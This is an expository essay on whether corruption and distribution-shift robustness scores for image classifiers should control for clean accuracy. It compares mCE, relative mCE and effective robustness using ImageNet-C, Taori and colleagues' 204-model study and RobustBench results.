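# Whether Robustness Metrics Should Control for Accuracy

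## How robustness to corrupted images is measured

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well when its inputs differ from those it learned from. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly, and its clean error is the share it labels incorrectly. Pictures outside the test set are often grainy, out of focus, obscured by fog or heavily compressed. Such an alteration is called a corruption if it leaves the correct label unchanged and was not designed to fool a particular model. Researchers measure robustness to corruptions by altering the test pictures in these ways and counting the classifier's errors on them.

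That second count alone may not show which classifier is more robust. Suppose classifier A mislabels 20 percent of clean pictures and 55 percent of noisy ones, while classifier B mislabels 50 percent and 58 percent. A is slightly better for labeling noisy pictures. But noise raises A's error rate by 35 percentage points and B's by only 8, so it seems odd to call A the more robust classifier.

An absolute score compares the 55 with the 58 without adjusting for clean accuracy, so A ranks higher. A controlled score uses subtraction, division or a fitted trend to remove whatever clean accuracy would account for, and B usually ranks higher. The choice affects how one reads the history of the field, because classifiers that are more accurate on clean pictures tend to do better on corrupted ones too. Absolute scores therefore improve along with ordinary accuracy, while controlled scores may not.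 The same difficulty arises in AI safety, where scores on many benchmarks rise with a model's general capability.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used a pair of classifiers much like A and B to explain why they proposed two scores instead of one. Their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, also introduced ImageNet-C, the test set that most of the later argument depends on.

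### The ImageNet-C test set

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the 50,000 validation images, which classifiers do not see in training, and ran each one through 15 corruption algorithms at five levels of severity. That makes 75 altered copies of every image, or 3.75 million pictures by the count in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019). The 15 types fall into four families:

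- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, colored specks of the kind that bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion, and zoom (the camera moving quickly toward the object).
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

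Some of these corruptions are hard to notice at the lowest severity, and at the highest the object can be nearly unrecognizable. Where they could, the designers also varied the corruption within each severity level, so that no two images get the same fog cloud. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) say that networks should not be trained on any of the benchmark's 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they discourage the practice and ask researchers who do it to say so. Researchers may use other training data, standard augmentations such as cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the set, such as uniform noise. The benchmark is meant to test how well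 a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on. Earlier experiments had found that a network fine-tuned on one type of blur does not necessarily perform well on another, so a good score after training on the test corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate the network's general robustness. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions, one per family.

Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy across many image alterations that are chosen without regard to the model being tested. It differs from adversarial robustness, which is the model's worst-case accuracy when an attacker can choose, for each image, the small change most damaging to that model's performance.

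In symbols, the average that Hendrycks and Dietterich have in mind is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, $D$ is the distribution that ordinary test images come from, and $c$ is a corruption drawn from a set $C$ at something like its real-world frequency. The benchmark only approximates this, since it gives all 15 corruption types equal weight rather than estimating, for example, how often fog occurs compared with shot noise.

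### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on images with corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, where $s$ runs from 1 to 5. An error here means that the classifier's first-choice label is wrong. Write $\bar{E}_c^{f}$ for the average of these error rates over the five severities. The corruption error of $f$ on type $c$ is this average divided by AlexNet's:

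$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \bar{E}_c^{f} \,\big/\, \bar{E}_c^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^{f}.$$

Researchers write it as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, scores 100 by definition.

Each network's error rate is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet mislabels 92.3 percent of images with impulse noise but only 56.5 percent of images with altered brightness, averaged over the five severities. A plain average of error rates would give the most weight to the types on which every network makes many errors. After the division, each type contributes about equally, which is the reason *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* gives for it.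 Hendrycks and Dietterich say that "any baseline will do," but a different baseline changes the weights, so mCE values based on different baselines are not comparable.

Some papers use "mCE" for an error that is not divided by AlexNet's. *ODF-Net* (2026), a paper on a corruption-resistant network design, reports plain average error under that name and notes in a footnote that its values do not match the AlexNet-normalized ones. The two measures can differ substantially. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has a normalized mCE of 76.7 percent, but its plain average error on the same images works out to about 61 percent.

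So far clean error has played no part. It enters with the second score. Write $E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}$ for the clean error of $f$. Then

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)},$$

and relative mCE is again the average over the 15 types. The numerator is the rise in error from clean to corrupted images, and the denominator is AlexNet's rise on the same corruption. (The paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, but its published values come out only if one subtracts clean error at every severity.) A relative mCE above 100 means that corruption adds more errors, on average, than it adds for AlexNet.

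The two scores rank the imagined classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, a corruption that raises AlexNet's error from 43.5 percent to 88.6. Classifier A has a corruption error of 55/88.6, or 62 percent, and B has 65 percent, so A is slightly better. On the relative score, A has 35/45.1, or 78 percent, and B has 8/45.1, or 18 percent, so B is far better.

Relative mCE therefore controls for accuracy with a simple subtraction. The later effective robustness metric instead uses a trend fitted to other models. Whether either adjustment is sound is a separate question from what the first results showed.

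### The first results

In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich computed both scores for a series of well-known networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. They based their main historical claim on the networks in the upper part of the table, down to ResNet-50. They treated the newer designs in the last four rows separately. All values are percentages.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
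| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

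From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent and mCE, the absolute score, fell from 100 to 76.7, a clear improvement. But relative mCE worsened to 105.0, and no network in the upper part of the table has a better relative mCE than AlexNet.

AlexNet's raw error rate averages about 79 percent over the 15 corruption types, which is 35 percentage points above its error rate on clean images. ResNet-50's averages about 61 percent, or 37 points above its clean error rate. ResNet-50 therefore improved on AlexNet by nearly 20 points on clean images and by about 18 points on corrupted ones.

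ResNet-50's relative corruption error averages 105.0, but it also varies widely by corruption. It is 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, where ResNet-50 loses less accuracy than AlexNet, but 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic stretching. AlexNet loses only about 17 points to JPEG compression, so the few extra points ResNet-50 loses there are a large percentage increase.

The newer designs, DenseNet and ResNeXt, break the pattern by improving both scores. DenseNet feeds each layer the outputs of the earlier ones, and ResNeXt splits each layer into many parallel branches. DenseNet-121's clean error is 1.7 points *worse* than ResNet-50's, yet its mCE is lower (73.4 against 76.7) and so is its relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0), so better clean accuracy can't explain the improvement. ResNeXt-50's clean error is one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is more than eight points lower,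 and its relative mCE is 88.6. Size helped as well, with the larger ResNeXt-101 reaching an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

These figures are now out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 and a clean accuracy of 88.4 percent for the large vision model of the same name. Two competitors with slightly higher clean accuracy, PEcore at 89.3 percent and SigLIP 2 at 89.1, have mCEs of 22.7 and 30.0. So models with almost the same clean accuracy can still differ a lot under corruption. Comparing these numbers with the 2019 ones is risky, however. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the huge web collections used to train many current models already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Those models have in effect trained on the test corruptions, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

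The two kinds of score also disagree on newer models. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies mCE to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and replaces AlexNet with the model that has the lowest clean accuracy. It also reports a drop-based score, which is the accuracy a model loses to corruption divided by the accuracy it gains from seeing the picture at all. On MMMU-Pro, a test of professional-level questions, InternVL3.5-14B has the best mCE of nine models, at 85.0, and Qwen3-VL-4B is well behind at 98.9. On the drop-based score, Qwen3-VL-4B comes first with a value below zero, meaning that it did slightly better on average when the pictures were corrupted. Qwen3-VL-4B is a real example of classifier B, and its first place doesn't look much like a success, because it had little accuracy to lose. It answers 31.5 percent of the questions correctly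 with clean pictures, against 42.0 for InternVL3.5-14B, and seeing the picture adds only 7.1 points to its accuracy.

### Two readings in one paper

Hendrycks and Dietterich drew two conclusions from their results, and each has become a starting point for one side of the dispute.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" concludes that the gains in corruption robustness from AlexNet to ResNet are "mostly explained by accuracy improvements." The fall in mCE across these networks suggests that architectures slowly and steadily improved their representations, but the paper infers from relative mCE that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed." The abstract includes a version of this finding.

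They also control for clean accuracy informally in places where they do not compute the relative score. In one experiment, they average ResNet-50's predictions over ten crops of each picture. This lowers mCE, but no faster than it raises accuracy, so they count it as a contribution to accuracy and "not noticeably to robustness." In another, they test CondenseNet, a network pruned to a small size, which has a clean error of 26.3 percent and an mCE of 80.8. They judge it slightly less robust than larger models of similar accuracy.

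Hendrycks and Dietterich draw their second conclusion from DenseNet and ResNeXt. The designers of these networks had claimed that the networks learn stronger representations than ResNet, meaning internal features that better capture what is in a picture. The main evidence had been a small, hard-won drop in clean error. Hendrycks and Dietterich think mCE shows the superiority far more clearly, and they suggest that corruption robustness may be a better gauge of future progress in representation learning than clean error. The 2018 version contains the same argument, but refers to "object recognition" instead of "representation learning" and relies on mCE alone. The 2019 version adds the relative figures for DenseNet and ResNeXt in parentheses.

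The two conclusions are compatible, because they concern different networks and both scores improved on the newer ones. But they suggest different answers about a network like VGG-19, whose mCE is 11 points better than AlexNet's and whose relative mCE is 23 points worse. VGG-19 is better than AlexNet if a lower mCE is a sign of better representations, but worse if only the part of mCE that accuracy does not explain should count.

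The second conclusion also depends, in a sense, on the first. Corruption robustness could hardly be a better measure than clean error if it only repeated the same information. It adds information in cases like DenseNet-121, where the two disagree. That is a reason to care about the part of mCE that clean accuracy leaves unexplained, but it does not follow that the rest should be subtracted from the score. Researchers could instead report both numbers and let readers compare them. Eleven networks on one dataset could not settle the question, and researchers have since defended both positions at length.

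Some people want a robustness score that controls for clean accuracy. They define robustness as performance on corrupted images beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts, so a gain that comes from accuracy alone should not count. Others prefer an absolute score because they care about how often the model is right on corrupted images, whatever the reason.

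## The case for controlling for clean accuracy

The argument for controlling for clean accuracy is that when an image classifier trained with a new robustness method does better on corrupted images than earlier classifiers, the method may not be the reason. If the new classifier is also more accurate on clean images, it would probably have done better on corrupted ones anyway.

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

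1. Robustness is a different property from accuracy. Two classifiers can have the same clean accuracy and lose very different amounts of it when the pictures change.
2. Clean accuracy keeps rising whether or not anyone works on robustness, because researchers pursue it for its own sake. Accuracy on altered pictures tends to rise with it.
3. A score that mixes the two therefore can't show whether a robustness method worked, since an improvement could come from either.
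4. So a robustness score should report only the part of a model's performance on altered pictures that its clean accuracy does not explain.

Taori, Dave and colleagues argued for this position in detail and tested it on a large scale in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They pointed out that papers on robustness typically defend a method by showing that accuracy rose on some robustness test set. They found that in many cases the model's higher clean accuracy could explain the gain.

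To show that robustness and accuracy differ, Taori and colleagues imagine two models much like classifiers A and B. The first labels 80 percent of standard test pictures correctly and 75 percent of shifted ones, and the second labels 90 percent and 76 percent correctly. They would call the first more robust because its accuracy drops only 5 points under the shift, while the second's drops 14.

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, take a similar view. They call robustness "a relative, rather than absolute, measure of model performance," and they want every robustness evaluation to separate performance on ordinary data from performance on altered data. This supports the first premise better than it supports the conclusion, because an evaluation can separate the two by reporting both numbers without subtracting one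 from the other. They also describe a robust model as one that handles both common and rare kinds of images properly, and a defender of absolute scores could accept that description.

The premise that accuracy rises anyway matters mostly for deciding which research to reward. A company that wants a more accurate classifier will build one without encouragement from robustness researchers. If the resulting gain on foggy images counts as progress in robustness, the field can seem to advance steadily on a problem that few people are working on.

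Clean accuracy is a confounder, a third factor that can make two things look related when neither affects the other. Gu and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers that cope well with changes in brightness, hue and saturation also cope well with the small differences between neighboring video frames, with correlations near 0.95. Taori and colleagues corrected for clean accuracy and found only weak correlations, of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The two groups also prepared their video data differently, which may explain part of the gap. But one network in the later study makes confounding plausible. It had trained on pictures with altered saturation, and it lost only 1 percent of accuracy under that corruption, compared with 12 percent for a baseline network. On the video frames it lost 18 percent, nearly as much as the baseline's 19 percent.

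The attribution argument is strongest when a method changes clean accuracy. If a researcher trains the same network with and without the method, and clean accuracy is the same both times, the two absolute scores already show the method's effect on robustness. A controlled score is needed when clean accuracy also changes, or when the networks being compared differ in many ways.

### Computing effective robustness

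Taori and colleagues call their controlled score effective robustness. It compares a model's robustness with that expected of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. They designed it for any distribution shift, meaning any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on, so it applies to new photographs as well as corrupted copies of old ones. The computation has five steps.

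1. Choose two test sets with the same categories. One resembles the training data, and accuracy on it is in-distribution accuracy, which for an ImageNet classifier is simply its clean accuracy. The other contains the shift, and accuracy on it is out-of-distribution accuracy. For a model $f$, write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the first accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for the second. If the shifted set covers only some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, cut the standard set down to match.
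2. Collect baseline models and plot each one as a point, with $\mathrm{acc}_1$ on the horizontal axis and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ on the vertical. Taori and colleagues use 78 "standard" networks, from AlexNet to the much newer EfficientNet, that had only the usual ImageNet training set and no special technique for robustness.
3. Rescale both axes with the logit function, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
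4. Fit a straight line to the baseline points on the rescaled axes. Converted back to ordinary percentages, the line becomes a curve $\beta$, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard model whose in-distribution accuracy is $x$.
5. Subtract that expected accuracy from the model's actual accuracy on the shifted set.

In symbols, with $a$ and $b$ for the slope and intercept of the fitted line,

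$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b,$$

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

The quantity $\rho(f)$ is the effective robustness of $f$, in percentage points. It is zero for a model on the trend and positive for a model that does better than its clean accuracy predicts.

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Going from 50 to 55 percent accuracy is a step of 0.20 on the logit scale, while going from 90 to 95 percent is a step of 0.75. This fits the common intuition that a model's last few errors are the hardest to remove, but the main reason for using the logit was that it brought the baseline points closest to a straight line.

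One example from the study is a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment, which creates extra training pictures by running the originals through a deliberately distorted image-processing network, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture. This network labels 75.8 percent of clean pictures and 58.3 percent of corrupted ones correctly. The trend predicts about 44.1 percent on corrupted pictures for a standard network with the same clean accuracy, so this network's effective robustness is 58.3 − 44.1, or 14.2 points. An ordinary ResNet-50, with 76.1 percent on clean pictures and 41.6 percent on corrupted ones, is about three points below the trend.

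Because the prediction comes from other models, a network's effective robustness depends on which models went into the fit.

### The gain over the original model

A high $\rho$ doesn't make a method useful. A method could greatly lower a network's clean accuracy while lowering its shifted accuracy slightly less than the trend predicts. The network would then rise above the trend but make more errors on both test sets than before.

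Taori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity. If $f'$ is the model with the robustness method and $f$ is the same model without it,

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

For the DeepAugment and AugMix network, $\tau$ on corrupted pictures is 58.3 − 41.6, or 16.7 points.

They call $\tau$ "relative robustness," an unfortunate name because $\tau$ has little to do with relative mCE. Because $\tau$ is the difference between two absolute scores, it makes no adjustment for clean accuracy, and "relative" means only relative to the original model. A higher $\tau$ is also better, whereas a lower relative mCE is better.

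In their view, a useful method should make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive. A method that makes the network more accurate overall can have a positive $\tau$ but a $\rho$ of zero, because its gain on the shifted images is only what its higher clean accuracy predicts. If a method sacrifices clean accuracy, it can have a positive $\rho$ and still do worse on the shifted images than the original network, which makes $\tau$ negative.

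Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it, is a real example of the second kind of failure. On two collections of video frames, networks trained this way averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. But among the versions of ResNet-50, average $\tau$ was −8.5 points on one collection and −0.7 on the other. The adversarially trained networks were unusually steady from frame to frame, but the ordinary ResNet-50 was right more often than its adversarially trained versions on both collections.

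### A test on 204 models

The study ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions, about a billion predictions in all, and was 100 times larger than earlier work of its kind. Besides the 78 standard networks, it describes 86 with some robustness method and 30 with much more training data. (Those groups add up to 194, ten short of the total.)

Most earlier research had used synthetic shifts, which alter existing pictures. The study includes many of these, among them the ImageNet-C corruptions, pictures repainted in artistic styles, and adversarial attacks. Its main interest, however, is in seven natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures:

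- Four are dataset shifts, where people collected new pictures of the same categories in a different way. ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set, ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and two more sets consist of single frames from videos.
- Two are consistency shifts. Each takes a video frame and a run of similar-looking neighbors, and counts the model as wrong if it mislabels any of them.
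- One, ImageNet-A, contains only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified.

People had checked the labels in these sets, so an ideal classifier should do about as well on them as on ImageNet.

Clean accuracy predicted performance on the dataset shifts very well. The fit had an $r^2$ (the share of the variation between models that the trend accounts for) of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on the two sets of video frames. A fit this close leaves little that a robustness method could have contributed. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) later tested such trends on other datasets and many more kinds of model.

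On ImageNetV2, the high-accuracy models that rose above the trend were mainly those trained on far more data. The differences were small, as a few entries from the study's list show. All values except the training data are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Training data or method | Clean accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2 | 2.1 |
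| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram pictures | 84.2 | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million Google pictures | 88.3 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million pictures | 79.2 | −0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Training on defocus blur | 31.9 | 1.3 |

EfficientNet-L2 illustrates the attribution argument. It classifies about 80.8 percent of ImageNetV2 correctly, an excellent absolute score, but a standard model with the same clean accuracy would get about 79.7 percent. Training on hundreds of millions of extra images reduced the drop between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Clean accuracy accounts for almost all the rest of the score.

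The ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images did no better than the trend predicted, so the quantity of data alone doesn't explain which models did well. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of the standard training set. Clean accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change. Removing whole categories had the same result. They suggest that the diversity of the data may matter, or that more data helps only once a model is close to its limit on the original test set, but they leave the question open.

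Based on these results, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) proposes closely studying models with more than one point of effective robustness because they behave differently from other models. It calls such models "exceedingly rare," and an absolute ranking would make them harder to find by mixing them with models that are merely accurate.

The other natural shifts don't all follow the same pattern. On ImageNet-A, the relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift isn't a single straight line. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select its images score close to chance, and above that level each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted a separate line to the models on each side of that level.

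Some robustness methods clearly worked on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. DeepAugment with AugMix reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An adversarially trained network with layers that remove noise from its internal features reached 22.7, with a $\tau$ of 5.7. Models trained on more data reached as much as 29.1 points, though their training images may have included renditions, which would make the test partly similar to their training data. So the paper's general finding that current methods give "little to no improvement" describes its main set of natural shifts better than it describes ImageNet-R.

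### From corruptions to natural shifts

The study found little support for the hope, which leads many people to study corruptions, that a network which can handle simulated noise and fog will also handle unforeseen changes in real images. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For effective robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

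The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is typical. It scores 14.2 points above the trend on corrupted images and 0.1 points below it on ImageNetV2.

Absolute scores would have hidden this. Accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy on ImageNetV2 both rise with clean accuracy, so they rise together across ordinary networks. The link looks weak only after one controls for clean accuracy. This is probably the study's best evidence for controlling, because researchers choosing what to work on could easily mistakenly assume that progress on one brings progress on the other.

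Still, the correlation of 0.24 on ImageNetV2 is low partly because nearly every model there was within about two points of the trend, while on corrupted pictures the range was 15 points or more. On the single video frames, where models differed more, the correlations with corruption robustness were 0.61 and 0.52. Taori and colleagues also found that some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predict performance on dataset shifts better than the average over all corruptions does. But training on brightness or blur did not produce much effective robustness on those shifts, so the relationship doesn't seem to be causal.

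They do not conclude that people should stop studying corruptions. They say that would be a misuse of the paper, since synthetic alterations can matter in their own right, as adversarial attacks do for security. A controlled score therefore applies only to the shift it was computed on, and controlling for clean accuracy on ImageNet-C does not make it a measure of robustness in general.

### Reviewers' doubts about the trend

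In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), reviewers question the metric's assumptions and how it controls for clean accuracy, but none of them objects to controlling for it.

One reviewer thought the paper explained well why robustness measures should control for accuracy, but added that "it doesn't inspire confidence that the proposed way of doing so is optimal." This reviewer saw a real need for the metric. With natural shifts there is no clean and corrupted version of the same picture to compare, and the reviewer knew of no earlier method of controlling for accuracy in that situation. But the review also lists several problems:

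- Fitting a trend to hundreds of models is cumbersome.
- ImageNet-A already needed two lines instead of one, and it is unclear what a researcher should do if some future dataset does not fit a line either.
- The paper did not discuss how its metrics relate to mCE and relative mCE.
- The definition of $\tau$ does not settle which baseline model to use. If the robustness method is a new architecture, there may be no "same model without it."

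The burden of fitting is the easiest of these to reduce. *imagenet testbed* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) provides public code for adding models and datasets, running the evaluations and plotting the results. The objection about $\tau$ is harder to answer, because the published definition still assumes that one model derives from another. It works for a new way of training ResNet-50 but has no obvious meaning for a network designed from scratch.

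Another reviewer, who called the work a "landmark study," agreed that the doubt about the shape of the trend was valid but did not think it made the method wrong. The reviewer thought that the logit fit predicted accuracy very well on every benchmark except ImageNet-A, and that the bend there showed what happens when people select pictures to defeat one model. The reviewer expected later researchers to look at their data before fitting a line, and thought a dataset that broke the trend might be worth studying for that reason. I think this is reasonable advice for researchers, but following it gives up some of the convenience of a standard score.

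The same reviewer objected to the prominence of ImageNetV2. Engstrom and colleagues had just argued, in May 2020, that most of the accuracy drop on that set came from subtle effects of the way its makers had replicated ImageNet. In their reply, Taori and colleagues cited an experiment by Shankar and colleagues in which people labeled ImageNetV2 pictures as accurately as ImageNet ones. They argued that people do not show the drop, whatever its cause, and that models should ideally match people. The reviewer wrote that this changed their view of the gap, but still thought ObjectNet would be the better main example.

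A third reviewer wanted evidence from beyond ImageNet, which is carefully curated and may limit how much natural variation such a study can capture. According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), all the reviewers appreciated how comprehensive the study was, and Taori and colleagues presented it as a spotlight talk that December. The reviews thus support the argument's premises more firmly than any one formula.

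### Choosing a model to deploy

People who favor controlled scores do not claim that the model with the highest score is the best one to use. Taori and colleagues say that training more accurate models is "clearly useful," and they introduced $\tau$ because a method can raise a model's effective robustness while making the model worse.

The last row of the table above is an extreme case. The ResNet-50 trained on defocus blur has slightly higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2 than EfficientNet-L2, 1.3 points against 1.1. But it mislabels more than two-thirds of clean pictures, while EfficientNet-L2 mislabels fewer than one in eight, so EfficientNet-L2 is clearly the better choice for classifying ordinary photographs.

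Of the two imaginary models described earlier, the one with 90 percent accuracy on standard pictures and 76 percent on shifted ones is less robust by the definition Taori and colleagues prefer. But it is right more often on both test sets, so it is the better choice for anyone who expects pictures like those in either set. The other model, whose accuracy drops only 5 points, would be better only if its smaller losses put it ahead under a harsher shift, and a test on milder pictures can't establish that.

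Adding $\tau$ does not fully solve the problem, because it compares a model only with its own earlier version. A method can improve a weak network on both measures and still leave it far less accurate than a stronger network that uses no robustness method. To choose between the two networks, a buyer needs their absolute accuracy on the kinds of pictures they will be used on.

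## The case for scoring performance on corrupted inputs as it stands

The main argument for absolute scores is that they measure what a buyer needs to know, which is how often the classifier is right on corrupted inputs. People submit a foggy picture to find out what is in it. If the answer is wrong, it helps them little that the classifier's accuracy is only a few points lower than in clear weather.

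Blind people who use the phone app VizWiz, for example, photograph something and typically wait nearly two minutes for a remote helper to describe it, so a good classifier would be useful to them. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had crowdworkers inspect 39,181 of these pictures and found that 41.0 percent were blurred. The photographers can't see the blur, so they can't tell when to distrust a classifier's answer.

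Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness does not include clean accuracy. Under that definition, an absolute score on corrupted inputs measures robustness directly, and subtracting clean accuracy from it gives a measure of something else.

Defenders of absolute scores can also argue that adjusting for clean accuracy does harm. A score based on the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy can improve when no user is better off, and it can favor a model that nobody should use.

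### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A program that answers "goldfish" to every picture would be right 0.1 percent of the time on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 pictures in each of its 1,000 categories. Fog doesn't change the correct labels or the program's answer, so its accuracy would be the same on foggy pictures. Its relative mCE would be a perfect 0, while the best network in the 2019 results scored 80.1. Its ordinary mCE would be about 129, worse than AlexNet's.

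Tests of stability have the same weakness. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, and they count how often a classifier changes its answer. The goldfish program never changes its answer. Real networks can also be more stable without being right more often. VGG-19 changes its answer less often than ResNet-18 (66.9 percent of AlexNet's rate, against 72.8 percent), but its mCE is worse (88.9 against 84.7).

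The usual reply is to report clean accuracy alongside the controlled score, which would expose the goldfish program's low accuracy. This works, but it means the controlled score is no longer sufficient on its own. Readers can also subtract the drop from clean accuracy to get corrupted accuracy, the number that absolute scorers wanted in the first place.

The goldfish example is also a weaker objection to effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy under corruption with a fitted trend. The goldfish program's accuracy under corruption is 0.1 percent and the trend can't predict less than zero, so the program's effective robustness is at most 0.1 percentage points.

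### More accurate on everything, but ranked lower

Suppose classifier C labels 60 percent of clean pictures and 54 percent of corrupted ones correctly, while classifier D labels 90 percent and 72 percent correctly. C ranks as more robust whether we measure the drop in accuracy (6 points versus 18) or the share of clean accuracy kept (90 percent versus 80 percent). But D is right more often on both clean and corrupted pictures, so it is the better choice for any mixture of the two.

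Classifiers A and B, which made relative mCE seem attractive, are a milder example of this. A is more accurate than B on both clean and noisy images.

It happens with real networks too. RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, publishes a table of ImageNet-C results on the software index PyPI. The table ranks networks by corrupted accuracy and also lists their clean accuracy. Some of its entries are below, with the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy added. All values are percentages or percentage points. "Stylized" pictures are ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of other images, which is meant to make a network rely less on texture.

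| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT Base, the top entry | 81.4 | 67.6 | 13.8 |
| ResNet-50 from *The Many Faces of Robustness* | 76.9 | 52.9 | 24.0 |
| ResNet-50, stylized pictures and photographs | 75.0 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| ResNet-50, the same, then photographs again | 77.6 | 42.0 | 35.6 |
| ResNet-50, stylized pictures only | 60.1 | 39.9 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.7 | 39.5 | 37.2 |
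| AlexNet | 56.2 | 21.1 | 35.1 |

AlexNet's accuracy drops less on corrupted pictures than the standard ResNet-50's, but the ResNet-50 classifies nearly twice as many of those pictures correctly. The network trained only on stylized pictures has the second-smallest drop of the seven. The network from *The Many Faces of Robustness* has a larger drop, even though it is 17 points more accurate than the stylized-only network on clean pictures and 13 points more accurate on corrupted ones.

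Effective robustness can also favor a model that scores lower on both ordinary and harder inputs. *DINOv3* compares several object detectors, which are programs that locate and name the objects in a picture. Two of them combine the same image network, EVA-02, with different detection systems, Co-DETR and Cascade. The Co-DETR version scores 65.4 on ordinary pictures and 63.7 on COCO-O, a test set of the same kinds of objects in harder conditions. The Cascade version scores slightly lower on both, at 64.1 and 63.6, but its effective robustness is higher (34.7 against 34.3).

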